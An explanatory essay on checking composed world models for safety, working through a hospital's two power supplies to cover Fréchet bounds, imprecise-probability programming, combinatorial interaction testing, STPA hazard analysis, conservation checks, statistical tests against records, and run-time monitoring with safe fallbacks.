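The upper limit holds because two events can't coincide more often than the rarer one happens. Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. For the hospital's two power supplies, the upper limit is 1 day in 100. This is ten times the real rate of 1 in 1,000, but it doesn't underestimate the risk, whereas assuming independence would give 1 in 10,000.

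The bound covers every common cause, including those nobody has thought of, as long as each module's own failure rate is right. The drawback is that adding backups doesn't lower the bound. A third supply of the same kind lowers the real rate to 1 day in 10,000, but the bound stays at 1 in 100. It therefore can't show that a system meets a limit of one in a million, however many such backups are added.

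Cautious bounds also add up. Suppose a model covers 100 hospitals like this one, and the safety specification limits the chance that any of them loses all power on a given day. The verifier has to add 100 bounds of 1 per cent, which gives 100 per cent, although the real chance is at most 10 per cent. A bound of 100 per cent allows a blackout somewhere every day, so the verifier would reject every plan.

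Modellers can tighten the bound with partial knowledge. Suppose the grid has failed on 30 days in the past eight years, and the generator failed on three of those days. With 95 per cent confidence, the generator then fails on at most about 24 per cent of the days when the grid is down, so

chance of total power loss ≤ 0.01 × 0.24 = 0.0024

or about 1 day in 420. This requires no theory of why the two supplies fail together, only that future outages resemble past ones.

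In general, the modeller does such a calculation by describing the set of all probability distributions that fit what is known, then finding the smallest and largest value of the prediction over that set. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) notes that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, does this efficiently for closed sets that contain every mixture of their members. The hospital calculation has four unknowns, one probability for each combination of working and failed supplies. With 300 two-state modules it would have 2³⁰⁰, so a large model needs a more compact description.

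### What named unknowns add

Named unknowns, which let several modules refer to the same choice, are one compact description. In his 2024 report for ARIA, Dalrymple listed how to implement them and whether they would help in practice as open questions. The language in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* now implements them. A modeller could use it to write that the grid has a 1 per cent chance of failing and that, if it fails, the generator has an unknown chance of failing, between 0 and 24 per cent. This would give the same bound of 0.0024.

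The paper's robot example shows how quickly ranges widen. Each move succeeds with a probability between 60 and 90 per cent, so two successes in a row have a probability between 36 and 81 per cent. For ten, the range would be 0.6 to 35 per cent. These figures come from multiplying the probabilities of separate moves. If a common cause could link the moves, the range for two successes would be 20 to 90 per cent.

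*Compositional imprecise probability* proves that named unknowns give tighter bounds than an older method of combining sets of distributions. The older method lets an unknown depend on how earlier chance events turned out, while a single name keeps it the same in every case. Keeping it the same is right for an urn with unknown contents, but could be dangerous for the hospital. If the modeller gives the generator one named failure rate of up to 2 per cent, whether or not the grid has failed, the bound on total power loss is 1 day in 5,000, but the real rate is five times as high. To allow for an unknown common cause, the modeller has to use separate names for the failure rate when the grid works and when it doesn't.

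Exact bounds also take a lot of computing. The number of cases doubles with each unknown, so 20 unknowns need about a million calculations. No known method avoids this growth in general. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* offers two shortcuts. The first uses gradient descent to search for the worst case, repeatedly adjusting the unknowns in the direction that makes the result worse. This search can miss the true worst case, and on the paper's test problem it stayed accurate only up to seven unknowns. The second carries ranges through the calculation in a single pass. The resulting range is never too narrow, but it can be too wide, as in one example where it is −5 to 5 and the exact answer is 0. A verifier can safely start with the ranges and do the exact calculation only where they are too wide.

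### Testing combinations

Bounds limit the damage from an unknown interaction but don't identify it. To identify one, engineers can test combinations of conditions. A model with 300 modules has 44,850 pairs and 4,455,100 triples, but engineers don't need a separate test for each, because one run of the assembled model includes all the modules.

*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that runs on three operating systems, three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases, with 34 permitted combinations. Nine well-chosen tests include every permitted pair of settings. Engineers call such a set a covering array.

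Suppose each of the 300 modules can be in a normal or a stressed state. Twelve runs are enough to cover every pair:

1. In the first run, all modules are normal.
2. Each module is stressed in exactly six of the other 11 runs, and no two modules have the same six. There are 462 ways to choose six runs from 11, so 300 modules fit.

Any two modules are both normal in the first run. Their sets of six runs differ, so each module is stressed in some run where the other is normal. Two sets of six must overlap when there are only 11 runs, so both modules are stressed together at least once.

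Testing larger combinations of inputs takes more runs. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs of ten values each. Exhaustive testing would take 10²⁰ tests, but about 20,000 could cover every combination of values for any four inputs. According to Dark Reading's *NIST Offers Improved Software Testing*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has several studies in which such test sets found as many faults as exhaustive testing, with 20 to 700 times fewer tests.

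Working out what a world model should predict is a bigger obstacle to testing it than computing time. As NIST's *Our Research Program* explains, testers normally need to know the correct output for each test. Nobody knows what would happen in a region where half of 300 processes are under stress. Engineers can stage a few combinations in the real world and ask experts about others. NIST adds that combination tests can reveal many faults even without known outputs. For example, a run that crashes or predicts a negative amount of diesel is clearly wrong.

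### Are pairs enough?

Studies of how many conditions it takes to trigger a software failure support testing pairs. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a failure that occurred only when the altitude setting was 0 metres and the flow was below 2.2 litres per minute, so a test of either condition without the other would miss it.

Kuhn and colleagues (2004) collected results from several fields. In 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of conditions could have found 97 per cent of the flaws, and the most complicated failure needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of failures, and none needed more than six. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei report in *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (2010) that 67 per cent of failures in a NASA application needed only one condition. Testing all pairs would have raised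 the detection rate to 93 per cent, and testing all triples to 98 per cent.

The least encouraging result comes from testing Remote Agent, software that planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. All-pairs tests found over 80 per cent of certain planning flaws but only about half of the engine and interface bugs. Of these, interface bugs are most like the errors that module-level review misses.

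The studies therefore don't justify testing only pairs of factors. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei warn that pairwise testing may miss 10 to 40 per cent of bugs or more, and consider it insufficient for mission-critical software. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors, but says even this doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

These figures may also overstate how well the method works, because they count only failures that somebody noticed and understood. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, only 109 had enough information for researchers to count the conditions each failure needed. A failure that needs eight conditions is probably among the hardest to diagnose, so such studies may seldom include one.

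*Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* applies the method to components as well as inputs, since interactions between components often cause bugs. World models add further difficulties. A software fault usually appears every time its conditions are met, but the hospital's generator fails on only one hot day in ten. Engineers who test it on a single hot day will probably see it work, and they need to test it on 29 hot days to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. The 2004 paper also warns that the method may work less well when failures depend on the order of events, as they often do in an epidemic or a cascade of power cuts.

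Most importantly, testers can combine only the factors they have listed. *M³-Test* (2026), a study of AI systems that answer questions about images, points out that the choice of factors determines what a covering array guarantees. If nobody lists heat, the tests can cover every combination of load, fuel and time of day without including a hot day. Ariane 5, a European rocket, was lost on its first flight because its horizontal speed was higher than its predecessor's, and testing that one value would have been enough to find the problem.

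Coverage is still a useful measure if the factors are sensible. Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 test sets for eight open-source projects and found that the share of value combinations a set covers predicts how well it detects faults. *M³-Test* cites evidence that coverage of a neural network's internal activity can fail to predict this. Modellers should therefore count combinations of real conditions, such as heat and load, rather than internal variables.

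### Analysing hazards from the whole system

To find missing factors, people have to think about the real hospital before they look at its model. Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment on missile programs with John Knight, later developed a method for this called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It treats accidents as failures of control, so it includes accidents in which every component works as designed. Analysts take four steps:

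1. They list the losses they want to prevent, such as the death of a patient on a ventilator, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, including people, and what information each controller gets back.
3. For each control action, they consider four ways it could be unsafe. The controller may fail to take it, take it when it does harm, take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or too late.
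4. They look for scenarios that would lead to each unsafe action.

For example, running the generator does harm if the exhaust reaches the air intake of the operating theatres. The generator stops too soon if the boiler has been using the same diesel tank. It doesn't run at all if it has overheated and shut down, and an engineer thinking about heat may remember that hot weather also overloads the grid. The analysts can then compare their diagram with the model's wiring diagram and look for every influence that has no wire in the model.

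If the hospital has 40 control actions, step 3 produces 160 questions, far fewer than the 30,000 needed for a complete list of side effects in a model with 100 modules. STPA is also good at finding feedback that passes through people, because it treats operators and customers as part of the system.

But the result depends on the experience of the people doing the analysis, and they may all overlook the same flood. STPA also gives no probabilities, so it can show that heat matters but not whether the hospital meets its limit. It suits a power grid better than an epidemic, where nobody controls most of what happens. If an AI planner proposes a control action that people have never used, the analysts must repeat the last two steps.

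### Totals that have to balance

Some interaction errors break a law that the whole model must obey. For any quantity that can't appear or disappear, such as water, energy or diesel,

change in the total = what enters − what leaves

Transfers between modules should cancel out, and a program can check that they do without knowing how any module works. Adding up what the hospital's generator and boiler take from the diesel tank would show that the tank runs dry too soon. A similar check on the dry-land vegetation model would show that plants grow using water the model never removed from the ground. These checks usually catch wrong units too, because those upset the balance.

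Checking conserved quantities takes little work, because somebody writes one rule for each quantity and the program applies it to every run, including runs about futures that nobody has observed. Another check on the whole system, which also takes little work, is to compute everything that a team of agents can reach together, as Spera does.

A balance check does not detect a common cause. In the hospital model that assumes the supplies fail independently, the probabilities of the four outcomes add up to one and each supply has the right failure rate, just as in the correct model. The check also does not detect a process that is missing from the model. For example, the model of the block of flats still balances when it leaves out the tenants' plug-in heaters.

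A measured total can reveal power use that the model misses, which a total calculated from the model can't. If the main electricity meter shows 16 kW on a cold evening and the loads in the model add up to 10 kW, something is drawing the other 6 kW. The engineer can notice this gap without having thought of heaters.

### Comparing the assembled model with records

The modeller can hardly detect the common cause from the average fit to the hospital's records. A test aimed at the interaction works better. If failures were independent, the generator would fail on 1 per cent of the days when the grid is down, or 0.3 times on average in 30 outages. The chance of three or more failures would be about 0.3 per cent, so the three actual failures are strong evidence against independence.

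The modeller can't do this for every pair, though. With 44,850 pairs and a false-alarm rate of 0.3 per cent, about 150 pairs would look suspicious by chance. It is better to test only pairs whose joint failure would break the safety specification, or to demand stronger evidence, which requires longer records.

Pooling records also saves time. Fifty similar hospitals would collect eight years' worth of data in two months. But if all 50 are in one region and the two months are in winter, the data will contain no hot days, and the independence assumption will appear to hold. The pool has to include different climates and seasons.

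When records are short, modellers may compare their model with a second one, such as a simulator trained on raw data. Wang and colleagues note that a model's value as an evaluator depends on whether it is independent enough of what it evaluates and covers the relevant operating conditions, and they warn that shared data can make two parts of a system fail in the same way. For example, two models trained on data from the same mild decade will make similar predictions about heatwaves, and both may be wrong.

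### Monitoring and a safe fallback

Some interactions will get past all these checks, so engineers also monitor the system while it runs. Ammann includes run-time monitoring in ARIA's plans as an extra layer of defence, with software checking whether new observations fit the mathematical model. She also envisages a single certificate for the joint behaviour of a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. Certifying each part separately would not be enough, because even a good monitor and a good backup don't help if the system switches to the backup too late.

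In the block of flats, the monitor has to switch to a backup boiler early enough to keep bedrooms at 16 °C:

switching temperature = lowest safe temperature + fastest fall per hour × hours until the backup works

If a room loses 0.3 degrees an hour and the backup needs three hours, the monitor must switch to the backup at 16.9 °C to keep the room from falling below 16 °C. With a window open, the room might lose 1 degree an hour, and the monitor would have to switch at 19 °C. The estimate of how fast the room could cool comes from the world model, but it is much easier to justify than a forecast for the whole winter.

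Monitoring can catch even an interaction that nobody has imagined, but a sudden loss of both power supplies gives no warning.

Sensors can also be wrong. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) describes a shield, a program that checks whether an agent's actions are allowed. The shield represents uncertain perception as a set of probability distributions over the possible states and judges each action by the worst result in that set, which makes it cautious when the readings are unclear.

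False alarms are the main ongoing burden of monitoring. If a monitor checks 300 quantities every hour and each check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, it will raise about seven a day, and the staff will soon ignore them. Limiting false alarms to one a year requires a chance of about 1 in 2.6 million per check. Engineers can achieve this by widening the tolerances, but the monitor will then detect real trouble later.

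### An order of checks for the hospital

Suppose the hospital's safety specification allows total power loss on at most 1 day in 500. A sensible approach is to run the cheap checks first and use their results to decide where to spend money.

1. **Declarations and totals.** A program compares units, time scales and valid ranges, and adds up the use of every shared resource. It finds the overdrawn diesel tank and the peak load that the daily average concealed. Once the authors have filled in their declarations, this takes minutes.

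2. **The bound without independence.** The verifier uses 1 day in 100, which fails the specification. Had the specification allowed 1 in 50, the modeller could have stopped investigating the dependence here. Now she knows that the joint failure needs more evidence.

3. **Hazard analysis.** Engineers, nurses and grid operators spend some days on STPA. They find the exhaust fumes and suspect heat. The modeller adds air quality and weather to the interfaces.

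4. **Records.** The three generator failures in 30 outages rule out independence and give a bound of 1 day in 420, which is still not enough. The modeller therefore looks at hot days separately. Ten years of grid records include about 365 of them, and hospitals with the same type of generator contribute as many hot-day tests. Each supply failed on about a tenth of these days, so with 95 per cent confidence each one's rate on hot days is at most about 13 per cent. If heat is the only common cause, the chance of total power loss is at most 0.1 × 0.13 × 0.13, or about 1 day in 590. That meets the specification. Heat alone also predicts three generator failures in 30 outages, so the records show no sign of a second common cause, although 30 outages could easily hide a weak one.

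5. **Live tests of combinations.** Engineers choose six conditions: heat, peak load, a running boiler, a half-empty tank, night staffing and a three-day outage. Trying every combination would take 64 tests, but about a dozen can cover all triples. They keep the grid available in case the generator fails. These tests are by far the most expensive check, since six runs of three days would burn about 86,000 litres of diesel.

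6. **Monitoring and fallback.** Staff watch the weather forecast, the fuel level and the generator's temperature, and postpone planned operations when a heatwave coincides with a strained grid. Batteries keep the ventilators running if both supplies fail anyway. The batteries need a cool room, or the heat may disable them on the same day.
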